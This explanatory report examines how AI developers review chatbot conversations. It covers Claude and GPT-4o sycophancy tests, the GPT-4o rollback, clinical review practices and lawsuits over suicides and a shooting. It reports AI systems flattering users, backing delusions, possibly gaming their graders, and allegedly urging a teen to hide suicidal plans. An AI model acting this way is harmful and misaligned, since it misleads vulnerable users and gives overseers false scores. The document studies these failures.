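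### Whether the new training data caused the improvement

Many things change between one model and the next, so Anthropic says it can't make causal claims about how much the new data contributed. To find out, it would need to train two models that differed only in whether their training data included the relationship scenarios.

The improvement outside relationships could have come from the scenarios or from an unrelated change to the model that reduced sycophancy everywhere. Anthropic describes it as generalisation, meaning that what Claude learned from arguments about partners also helped with careers and money. That is plausible, since people push back in similar ways on every subject. But the scenarios would be a more convincing cause if only relationship guidance had improved.

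The choice of test conversations may also have favoured the new models. Anthropic built its test from conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. If some of those came from Opus 4.6, the test included cases chosen because Opus 4.6 had failed them. Opus 4.7 would then probably score better even if the two models were equally prone to sycophancy. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations came from each model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

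Automated graders did nearly all the judging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations in the study, and staff checked a small subset that users had agreed to share. If the grader wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable conversations, about half of the 9% flagged overall would be false alarms. Such errors would make a real improvement look smaller. A more worrying possibility, as with OpenAI's taxonomies, is that the model merely learned to score well with its graders. One Claude model graded answers in training and another graded conversations for the study, and both may score a certain style of polite disagreement too highly.

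The published sample covers March and April, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is from 7 April, and its *System Prompts* page dates the instructions for Opus 4.7 to 16 April. Conversations from late April therefore can't have shaped either model. The training must have drawn on earlier findings, or at most on the first part of this sample, and the study doesn't specify which. The published rates are still good evidence that the problem existed, but they may not be the numbers that led Anthropic to work on it. Some of the late April conversations may even have been with Opus 4.7, in which case the 25% already mixes old and new behaviour.

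Other tests of Opus 4.7 were less encouraging. According to the news report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), the model scored about the same for sycophancy as earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models in Petri, Anthropic's automated audit. It scored noticeably better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Anthropic's expert testers also reported "sycophantic agreement under pushback", the fault that the new scenarios targeted.

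These results are consistent with the stress test. Petri scores combine how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, across a wider range of situations, and earlier Claude models already scored well. A model could get much better at recovering from bad relationship advice without its score changing much. The testers' comment shows that the fault remained, but it doesn't show that the fault was as common as before.

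Opus 4.7 is probably better than Opus 4.6 at recovering from this kind of conversation. The scenarios probably helped, since they trained almost exactly the behavior that the test measured. But the study leaves out the last step, which is to report how often Opus 4.7 is sycophantic in ordinary relationship conversations where it is the model from the start. Outside researchers could help measure that if Anthropic extended its Insights pilot.

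### The December 2025 stress tests

Anthropic had already used prefilled tests in December 2025, on conversations about suicide and self-harm. It published the results alongside those of two easier tests, in which the model either answered a single message from someone clearly at risk or had to respond well over several turns. The models ran without the system prompt so the scores would reflect training alone.

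| Appropriate responses on suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Prefilled stress test | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Whether a developer sees a problem can depend on which test it runs. A developer that ran only the single-message test would have thought Opus 4.1 nearly as good as its successors, but on the stress test Opus 4.1 recovered in about a third of conversations and Opus 4.5 in nine out of ten.

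Like OpenAI's hard test cases, these conversations can't show how often a model fails real users. But real users may create a similar situation when they return to a long conversation after an upgrade, because the new model then receives a history that the old one wrote.

Anthropic ran a second stress test on sycophancy, and the results were much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%, and Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, in 37%.

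The 91% and the 10% aren't directly comparable. For the sycophancy test, Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting for bad responses from Claude, so some may have contained little to correct. If the grader still required a correction, the scores would be too low for all three models. But if all three faced the same conversations, this doesn't explain why Haiku did nearly four times as well as Opus.

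Anthropic attributes that difference to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found in testing that users could sometimes find this excessive. It then reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5, which it thinks probably explains the low score. Opus 4.5 still did very well in an automated audit in which one model played out long scenarios with it and another graded the transcript. In that audit, all three 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Opus 4.5 seems to have been good at avoiding flattery in the first place but poor at stopping once it had started.

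A developer has to set this balance for all users at once. A model that is too warm tells Dan that his wife is controlling, while one that is too critical makes someone who has finally decided to leave a violent partner defend that decision.

The two aims conflict only partly. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and only slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. That looks like a good trade-off, though the scores don't measure how much the extra discouragement hurt users. It helps that Anthropic measured both faults, because a model that argued with everyone would do very well on a test for sycophancy alone.

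### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, added that some expert testers had felt uneasy about the model before its release. This showed that the episode involved a decision to launch despite a warning as well as a training problem. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found the first explanation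 "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

The sycophancy came from the reward signals used in training, not from the specification. OpenAI's Model Spec of 11 April, two weeks before the release, had a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

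This can happen without anyone choosing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6.5, even though the answers and the specification are the same.

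OpenAI thinks other parts of the update, including changes to memory and fresher data, may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, so the fault may have appeared only when the changes were combined.

Before the launch, OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence:

- Its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, hadn't yet become part of the release process.
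- The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary ones.
- In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update.
- Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

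OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring the earlier model was much faster than a full pass through the loop, because OpenAI had a better model ready and could bring it back before understanding what had gone wrong. On 2 May, OpenAI was still calling its explanation an early assessment. Restoring an old version doesn't help with faults that the old version shares, such as Claude's habit of siding with one spouse.

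### Why the user data outweighed the testers

The user data was weaker evidence for the update than it looked, because it showed only whether people liked the replies. The testers were concerned about whether the replies were good for them. Suppose that each version gets 50,000 ratings and the share of thumbs-up rises from 80% to 82%. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large, so it would seem foolish to hold back the update over a few colleagues' vague feeling. But data from ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more certain about whether people liked the replies.

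The update also had an unfair advantage in the A/B test, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training and the test included the same kind of rating. The other measures, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, could easily favour flattery too. Because all three measures shared this weakness, their encouraging results were much weaker evidence than three independent results would have been.

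Averages also hide the few users most at risk, who may like the flattery as much as anyone.

The testers had read actual replies and noticed something that no test measured. Their judgment was the closest thing in the process to a supervisor's. But in supervision, "something feels off" starts the discussion, and the supervisor asks what prompted the feeling. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to withhold the update based on subjective impressions. A middle option would have been to delay it for a week while the testers reread the replies that had bothered them and someone wrote a test for what they found.

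OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' unease was defensible. Testers can dislike a new version merely because it is unfamiliar, and OpenAI doesn't reveal how often they had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If that happened often, their warning was weak evidence at the time, even though it proved right. A company that let any vague doubt stop a launch would also delay many real improvements.

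OpenAI now says the decision was wrong and has promised to change its procedures. Under the promised changes, problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could formally block a launch, even if the evidence is a qualitative impression and the A/B results look good. Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision, and sycophancy tests would become part of the release process. OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its first explanation, it had said it would give long-term user satisfaction more weight when collecting and using feedback.

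The new blocking rule addresses the mistake most directly, because it formally counts testers' judgment alongside the metrics. It still depends on managers being willing to delay a popular update over a concern that nobody can yet quantify. The sycophancy tests are more dependable, but they protect only against a fault OpenAI already knows about. For some launches, OpenAI also plans an early trial for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Their comments could be more detailed than a thumbs-up, but people who volunteer to try a new chatbot may be slow to complain that it is too agreeable.

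## What medicine and psychotherapy have learned from reviewing many cases

Health services have reviewed cases in bulk for decades, whereas AI developers have reviewed conversations in bulk for only a few years and mostly report on their own results. Researchers have tested some of the health services' practices in randomised trials. The measured benefits are mostly small, and only some of the reasons they are small apply to a language model.

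### Showing doctors their own figures

In audit and feedback, someone measures how often clinicians follow a standard and shows them the result. A GP might learn that she prescribes antibiotics for 60% of sore throats, while the best-performing practices in her area prescribe them for 20%.

*Audit and feedback*, the latest version of a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, includes 292 randomised trials from searches up to June 2020. Most of the clinicians were doctors, and the most common targets were prescribing and ordering tests. In the 177 trials that allowed a comparison with no feedback, feedback raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by a median of 2.7 percentage points, for example from 60% to about 63%. The middle half of the results ranged from no change to 8.6 points, so about a quarter showed no benefit or a worse outcome. The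 average weighted towards larger samples was higher, at 6.2 points.

The previous Cochrane review, which covered 140 trials, found a larger median improvement of 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*.

Feedback helped more where clinicians had been doing badly. It also helped more when it covered the clinician's own practice instead of the team's, compared it with top colleagues or a benchmark, and came with a specific plan for improvement. It worked better when it involved a colleague the clinician already knew and included some discussion. Feedback with all these features would be quite like a supervision session. Comparison with the average colleague made no clear difference. Repeated feedback had smaller effects, which the reviewers hadn't expected. Most of these findings come from comparing different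 trials with each other, so they are weaker evidence than the overall figures.

Much of that list is about persuading a person. A developer can retrain a model that handles a subject badly, without needing a respected colleague to persuade it. This may be partly why OpenAI's figures, such as the 65-point rise in compliance in its automated tests on psychosis and mania, are so much larger than Cochrane's. The comparison favors OpenAI, which designed those tests itself, whereas Cochrane's trials measured the care of actual patients. Still, a model probably responds to correction more fully than a busy doctor does. But the developer's staff have to persuade each other, and the testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update didn't persuade their colleagues.

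An audit usually measures whether the doctor provided the recommended care, not whether the patient recovered. This is sensible where trials have already shown that the care works. If a drug prevents second heart attacks, prescribing it to more of the right patients should prevent more heart attacks, so auditors don't need to track each patient's outcome.

The link between review and patient outcomes is less certain in psychotherapy. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes a German trial by Weck and colleagues with trainee therapists who were treating depression. Independent raters scored the therapists' competence on a standard scale, and some of the therapists received their scores with brief suggestions. Those therapists became more competent by the raters' standard, but their patients' depression and their relationships with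 their patients improved no more than in the other group. One trial can miss a small benefit, but the result is relevant to AI supervision because clinicians who grade a chatbot's replies do much the same work as these raters.

Unlike a hospital, a developer can therefore change how its model behaves in every conversation at once, but it rarely learns what happened to the people afterward. This combination can be dangerous when an audit standard is wrong. In a hospital, the harm is limited because doctors adopt the standard slowly and are only partly convinced by it, and some will notice that their patients are doing badly. A model trained to the same standard will follow it with everyone, and its transcripts will look fine to reviewers who use that standard.

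### Working backwards from deaths

In the UK, the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide, Homicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH), based at the University of Manchester, starts with every suicide in the country. It identifies the people who had been in contact with mental health services in the 12 months before their death and sends their clinicians a detailed questionnaire. NCISH's *Annual report 2026* (2026) counts 18,602 such patients between 2013 and 2023, about a quarter of all suicides.

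NCISH starts from a complete list of deaths, so it doesn't depend on anyone reporting or flagging a case, as much of the review of chatbot conversations does. Clinicians have consistently returned about 95% or more of the questionnaires. But NCISH relies on the clinicians' own accounts, which they write knowing how the case ended.

Most services have too few suicides to learn much from their own cases. Between 1997 and 2006, 91 services in England and Wales recorded 12,881 suicides, or about 14 a year each. If better care prevented one in ten, a typical service would have one or two fewer deaths a year, but the yearly number commonly varies by three or four by chance.

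In 2001, the inquiry published 12 recommendations for mental health services. *Implementation of mental health service recommendations in England and Wales* (While, Bickley and colleagues, 2012) studied what happened after services adopted nine of them. Three were changes to services: removing ligature points (fittings that patients could use to hang themselves) from wards, providing outreach teams for people who are hard to engage, and providing 24-hour crisis teams. Five were written policies on following up patients within seven days of discharge, responding to those who don't follow their treatment, treating those who also misuse drugs or alcohol, sharing information about risk with criminal justice agencies, and holding a review after a suicide. The last was training front-line staff in suicide risk at least every three years.

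The average service had adopted 0.3 of the nine changes by 1998 and 7.2 by 2006. Adoption was followed by a fall in suicide rates for seven of the changes, and the fall was statistically significant for three. The table shows these three and the removal of ligature points, with results for the patients each change was most likely to affect.

| Recommendation | Suicides per 10,000 patients a year, before and after | Rate in the most relevant group, before and after |
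|---|---|---|
| 24-hour crisis team | 11.44 to 9.32 | Community patients: 9.26 to 8.91 (not significant); in-patients: 16.39 to 11.68 |
| Policy on patients who also misuse drugs or alcohol | 10.55 to 9.61 | These patients: 2.35 to 2.27 (not significant) |
| Review by several professions after a suicide | 11.59 to 10.48 | No separate group |
| Removal of ligature points | No significant change | In-patients: 15.66 to 11.98 |

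These figures can't establish causation, as While and colleagues state. Nobody assigned services at random to adopt the recommendations, so a service with more money and steadier management may have adopted them early and also had fewer suicides for other reasons. To check whether suicide was falling everywhere, the researchers looked at services that hadn't adopted each recommendation, and found no significant fall there. This makes a general decline a less likely explanation, but most services had adopted most of the recommendations by 2006, so the comparison groups were small, and a real fall in a small group can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

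The last column of the table gives another reason for doubt. After services adopted a policy on patients who also misuse drugs or alcohol, the overall suicide rate fell, but the rate for those patients hardly moved. Crisis teams work mainly in the community, yet the clear fall after they were introduced was among in-patients. The teams may have changed who ended up on the wards, but services were also making wards safer at about the same time. The median year for removing ligature points was 2002, and the median year for setting up a crisis team was 2003. The case for removing ligature points is more convincing, because deaths fell among in-patients, including the deaths by hanging that the change was meant to prevent.

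The researchers also used one estimate of patient numbers, from 2003–05, for the whole decade. If a service saw many more patients in 2006 than in 1998, its rates would be wrong. One of the researchers, Louis Appleby, was England's national director for mental health from 2000 to 2010, so he was helping to evaluate changes made while he was in charge.

*Mental health service changes, organisational factors, and patient suicide in England* (2016) extended the work to 2012 and 19,248 deaths. Suicide rates were 21–29% lower after services made various changes, and the changes had more effect where fewer staff left. The study again compared rates before and after the changes, so the longer period makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out other explanations.

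Some researchers think the inquiry has achieved little. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* argues that NCISH and several similar initiatives "appear to have not made much difference to suicide mortality rates", and warns that investigators who know about a death will see warning signs that nobody could have recognised beforehand. The warning about hindsight applies equally to anyone who rereads a chatbot conversation after a tragedy. The argument from mortality rates is weaker, because patients account for about 26% of suicides. Preventing a tenth of their deaths would lower the national total by only 2.6%, which other changes could easily hide. NCISH reports that the rate among patients in England has fallen over the long term, though this could partly be because services now see more people with milder problems.

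NCISH also checks what effect its recommendations have had. England now requires services to contact patients within 72 hours of discharge from hospital. Suicides in the first week after discharge used to be most common on days three and four, but in 2020–2023 they peaked on days four and six. NCISH worries that early contact has "postponed rather than prevented" some of these suicides. There were only about 20 deaths on each of the peak days, so the shift may be due to chance. But a service that counted only how many patients it contacted in time would have recorded a success and missed this possible problem.

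A list of deaths leaves out the patients who lived. Nearly half of the patients who died by suicide lived alone, but that doesn't show that living alone is dangerous unless a smaller share of the surviving patients did. *Contacts with primary and secondary healthcare before suicide* compares patients in Wales who died by suicide with patients who didn't. A developer that studies only the conversations that went badly also lacks a comparison. If the model told a user in crisis that it would always be there for her, the developer needs to know how often it says this to people who are fine.

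A developer could improve on the design of While and colleagues' study by randomly giving half of its users a new version of the model, and it would know for certain which conversations used that version. But it wouldn't know which users had died. Coroners don't routinely tell OpenAI or Anthropic which of the dead had been using their chatbots, and the developers can't learn this from their logs.

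### Committees that watch a trial while it runs

In clinical trials, bulk review can lead to changes before the results are final. A group of experts called a data monitoring committee regularly examines the accumulating results and recommends whether the sponsor, usually a drug company, should continue, change or stop the trial. The FDA, the American drug regulator, describes how these committees should work in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The agency has said that its 2006 guidance will stand until the new version is final.

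The committee is often the only group that can see which patients got the new treatment and how they are doing. The FDA explains that someone needs to see both because a single case isn't always enough to show that a drug caused a harm. It can be enough for agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. But some older patients would have heart attacks without the drug, so the only way to tell whether it causes them is to compare the groups.

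Chatbots can cause both kinds of harm. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking her medication is enough to show a fault. But many people become lonelier over a winter without using a chatbot, so reviewers can't tell from a lonely user's transcripts whether the chatbot made her lonelier.

The main difference between OpenAI's council and such a committee is access to data. A trial's sponsor appoints the committee, as OpenAI appointed its council, but the sponsor normally doesn't see the comparative results as they accumulate, and the committee does. OpenAI holds all the data and decides what to include in the council's briefings. The FDA also wants the committee to be independent of the sponsor and of the people running the trial. OpenAI's council members work elsewhere, but the company sets most of their agenda.

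Trials also have stopping rules, which OpenAI's council lacks. A committee that looks at the data many times is likely to see a difference by chance eventually. If it looked five times and used the usual 5% threshold each time, a treatment with no effect would appear to help or harm at least once in about 14% of trials. Statisticians therefore set the thresholds in advance, and many designs require much stronger evidence at an early look than at the end. A developer that checks dozens of measures every week has an even bigger problem with false alarms. Deciding beforehand what would stop a release would keep the developer from overreacting to noise and make it harder to explain away a bad result because the product is popular.

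The FDA strongly recommends a data monitoring committee where participants risk serious harm, such as a stroke or death, but American regulations require one only for certain emergency trials without consent. The committee can only make recommendations. However, *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the committee should keep minutes of all its meetings and that the FDA can request them after the trial. A sponsor that ignored a recommendation to stop would therefore have to expect the regulator to read about it. By contrast, the public learned of the council's objection to adult mode only because somebody spoke to a newspaper.

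A developer could adopt most of this, but speed would be a difficulty. The GPT-4o update reached everyone in two days, so a committee that met every few months would have missed it. The FDA has a similar concern about short trials and suggests planned pauses, for example before researchers raise the dose. A developer could likewise pause a release at 1% of users until the committee has reviewed it.

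But a committee's judgment depends on which outcomes it sees. In a drug trial, it can count deaths and heart attacks in each group. In the A/B test of the GPT-4o update, the comparable figures showed only that people liked the new version. An independent committee that saw all those figures and nothing else would probably have told OpenAI to go ahead.

### Warning a therapist about one patient

Routine outcome monitoring, also called progress feedback, uses the records of many past patients to help a current patient. The patient regularly fills in a short standard questionnaire about symptoms and daily life. In the more advanced systems, software compares the answers with the course of recovery expected from earlier patients' data and warns the therapist if this patient is doing significantly worse. Some systems then offer further questionnaires or instructions to help the therapist find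 out what is going wrong.

Therapists need the warning because they are poor at predicting failure. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Hannan and colleagues in which clinicians predicted which of 550 patients would get worse. They named three patients, but 40 got worse. Correcting errors the practitioner can't see is the fourth job of supervision, and a simple questionnaire can do part of it.

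In the invented case from the first section, the counsellor's client might have filled in such a form before each session. If her scores had risen since the spring while similar clients' scores fell, the counsellor would have had a reason to worry months earlier. The form wouldn't have covered the weekend emails, so the counsellor would still have needed someone to ask about them.

The largest analysis, *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), covers 58 studies and 21,699 patients. It found that treatment with feedback reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations more than treatment without it. The average patient with feedback therefore ended up better off than about 56% of patients without it. The effect was about the same, at 0.17, for patients who weren't on track, even though the warnings are meant for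 them. Feedback also slightly reduced dropout.

The effect may be small partly because therapists ignore the reports. In one earlier trial that the 2021 analysis cites, only half of the therapists actively used them, and feedback helped only those therapists' patients. These therapists may already have been more conscientious, so the reports may not explain all of the benefit. The true effect could also be smaller than it looks, because many studies measured success with the same questionnaire that they used for the feedback, and patients who fill it in every week may learn what a good answer looks like.

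Warnings seem to work better when therapists also get help responding to them. In two of the analyses that the 2024 review summarises, including the one of 58 studies, the benefit for patients who weren't on track was between 0.35 and 0.49 when therapists also had tools for working out the problem. In one trial, warnings alone appeared to help, but the therapists had also been trained to resolve such problems with their supervisors. Other studies found no benefit from warnings alone, and suggested that warnings can demoralise therapists who don't know what to do next.

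Feedback may also help weaker therapists most. *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists* pools six trials with 131 therapists and 4,549 patients. A chatbot has no such gap because all its users have the same model. If that model is bad at noticing that people are getting worse, all its users are affected, whereas a weak therapist affects only their own clients.

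A developer could build something similar for users who agreed to it. Collecting the answers is possible, since OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have already asked nearly a thousand people about their loneliness and dependence over four weeks. With enough answers, software could estimate how loneliness usually changes among people who write to a chatbot at night, and detect when one user's is rising unusually fast. It could then add a note to the instructions for that user's next conversation. Half of the therapists in the trial didn't actively use their reports, but the model would at least process the note every time. Developers would also begin to learn how users are doing, and not only what they type.

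Such a system would have fewer false alarms than a search for emergencies in all messages. In Hannan's study, about 7% of patients got worse. If a detector were right 99% of the time, both for patients who got worse and for those who didn't, about 88% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 1% in the earlier example of psychosis and mania. Real systems are less accurate, but looking among people who already have the problem helps a great deal.

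The expected course of recovery is harder to apply to chatbot users. A patient starts therapy with an agreed problem and usually hopes to finish. Marta, the user who wrote to Claude nearly every night, never started treatment, and she also asks it for bread recipes, so it isn't obvious what "on track" would mean for her. Users who are getting worse may also be the first to stop answering questions, which would make the expected course look better than it is.

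The evidence for progress feedback is also weakest for the people developers worry about most. De Jong and colleagues find the strongest support among patients with common mental health problems. In studies of patients with very severe conditions, including in-patients treated for personality disorders and severe mood disorders, feedback had no benefit and may sometimes have done harm.

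## What review after the event does for the person in the conversation

Feedback on a patient's progress can help her because the warning reaches her therapist while she is still in treatment. Most reviews of chatbot conversations don't send a warning to anyone who could help the user in time. Suppose Anthropic finds that Claude has been telling lonely users that it will always be there for them, and trains the next model to stop. The update will help new users, but it will help Marta, a user who got that promise months ago, only if she is still writing to Claude. Even then, nobody will have asked whether she gave up on her sister in the meantime.

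Aggregate review therefore can't change what happens next to this client, which is the second job of supervision, unless someone also acts on the conversation that revealed the fault. Privacy protections can make this impossible. If an analyst using Clio finds that 400 people got the same bad advice, the analyst can't warn them because the safeguards hide their names. Anthropic's safety staff can trace some results to accounts, but the published example is a network of spammers rather than a user who needed help.

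### Detection, review and intervention

Helping one person can take three separate actions. Detection means noticing a sign of risk, which software usually does. Review means that a person reads the conversation and judges how serious the risk is. Intervention means changing what happens to the user. A developer can do any of these without the others. For example, it can count flagged conversations each month without reviewing them or intervening, have a clinician grade a month-old reply without intervening, or show a helpline banner without review.

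OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews conversations in which a user may be planning violence. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the flagged conversation in context, including any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.

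OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described human review for users who planned to harm others, but said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A suicidal user depended on the model's replies and on automatic safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks unsafe responses. This caution is reasonable because people may stop confiding in a chatbot that could send police to their home. But it meant that the system could detect that someone was in danger without getting another person involved, which is part of what the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death is about.

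### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had talked to ChatGPT about suicide many times. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the two sides agree on little else.

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the parents' lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems scored every message and image Adam sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. According to the lawyers, OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although it could have done so or sent messages for human review. They also allege that ChatGPT urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

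If those numbers are right, detection mostly worked, but the other two acts did not happen. A single flagged message might be a dark joke or a question for a school essay, but a rise from three a week to 20 is much harder to explain that way. A person who looked at the whole record would probably have seen the rise within minutes. According to the lawyers, detection did fail at the worst moment, when Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm.

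That last score comes from OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. Some of the numbers might therefore come from an analysis done after his death, although the lawyers present them as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time. Having 377 flags on file and not acting on them is a different failure from never running the check.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use, and that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly asked people around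 him for help and they had ignored him. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called this response "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders couldn't check either side's account at that point. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

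The 377 flags and the 100 referrals could both be accurate. The referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that ChatGPT intervened, but they also suggest that it kept repeating an intervention that wasn't working. A counsellor who had told a client ten times to ring a helpline, and saw him getting worse, would take the case to her supervisor and try something else, but ChatGPT had nobody to consult.

The case is still at an early stage. It is one of 13 lawsuits that a San Francisco judge coordinated in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). These steps organize the cases but don't decide whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026),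 in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight state attorneys general who announced separate suits against the company in a single week of October.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. Unlike in Adam Raine's case, OpenAI itself confirms that staff reviewed the account.

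CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had flagged the user for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the police. OpenAI said it decided that the activity didn't show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it contacted the Canadian police only after the attack.

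Accounts of what staff saw and said are less certain because they come from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. According to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which summarises the Journal's report, the user described scenes of gun violence in June 2025, an automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that some of them thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

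Detection and review therefore both took place, and OpenAI intervened by banning the attacker's account. But the ban applied only to that account, and it did not alert anyone who might have been able to help or stop her, although some of the staff reportedly thought she was dangerous. It may not even have kept her off ChatGPT. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that the company found the other account only after the police had named her. In November, Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, described a new allegation that ChatGPT advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If any of those conversations took place after June, the ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT.

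OpenAI's decision in June wasn't obviously unreasonable. The company says it avoids over-enforcement because unannounced police visits can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. Many people write violent scenes, and nearly all of them are harmless. The police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, so a report from OpenAI might have changed nothing, or it might have made them take the danger seriously. Judging the threshold fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts staff saw in 2025 whose owners never hurt anyone. Hindsight can also make the June posts look more alarming than they did at the time.

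After the attack, OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it would get better at catching banned users who return, strengthen its rules for contacting the police, and set up a direct point of contact with Canadian law enforcement. It also said that, under changes it had already made, it would have sent the attacker's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). By April, the company described its criteria as flexible enough for staff to report a credible danger even if the user hadn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a date.

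These changes are sensible and typical of aggregate review, in which one case that went badly improves the handling of later ones. Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The German broadcaster DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

Outsiders still can't check most of this. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and details of the attacker's interactions with its products. The company did not comply. In September the commissioner ordered it to provide the information, and the company has asked a court to review the order. Several victims and their families have also sued.

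### Trusted Contact

OpenAI has since built a way for review to reach an individual suicidal person in time. It began rolling out this feature, Trusted Contact, on 7 May 2026, 36 weeks after first saying it was considering something similar.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can name one other adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If automated systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact first. A small, specially trained team then reviews the situation and aims to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short notice.

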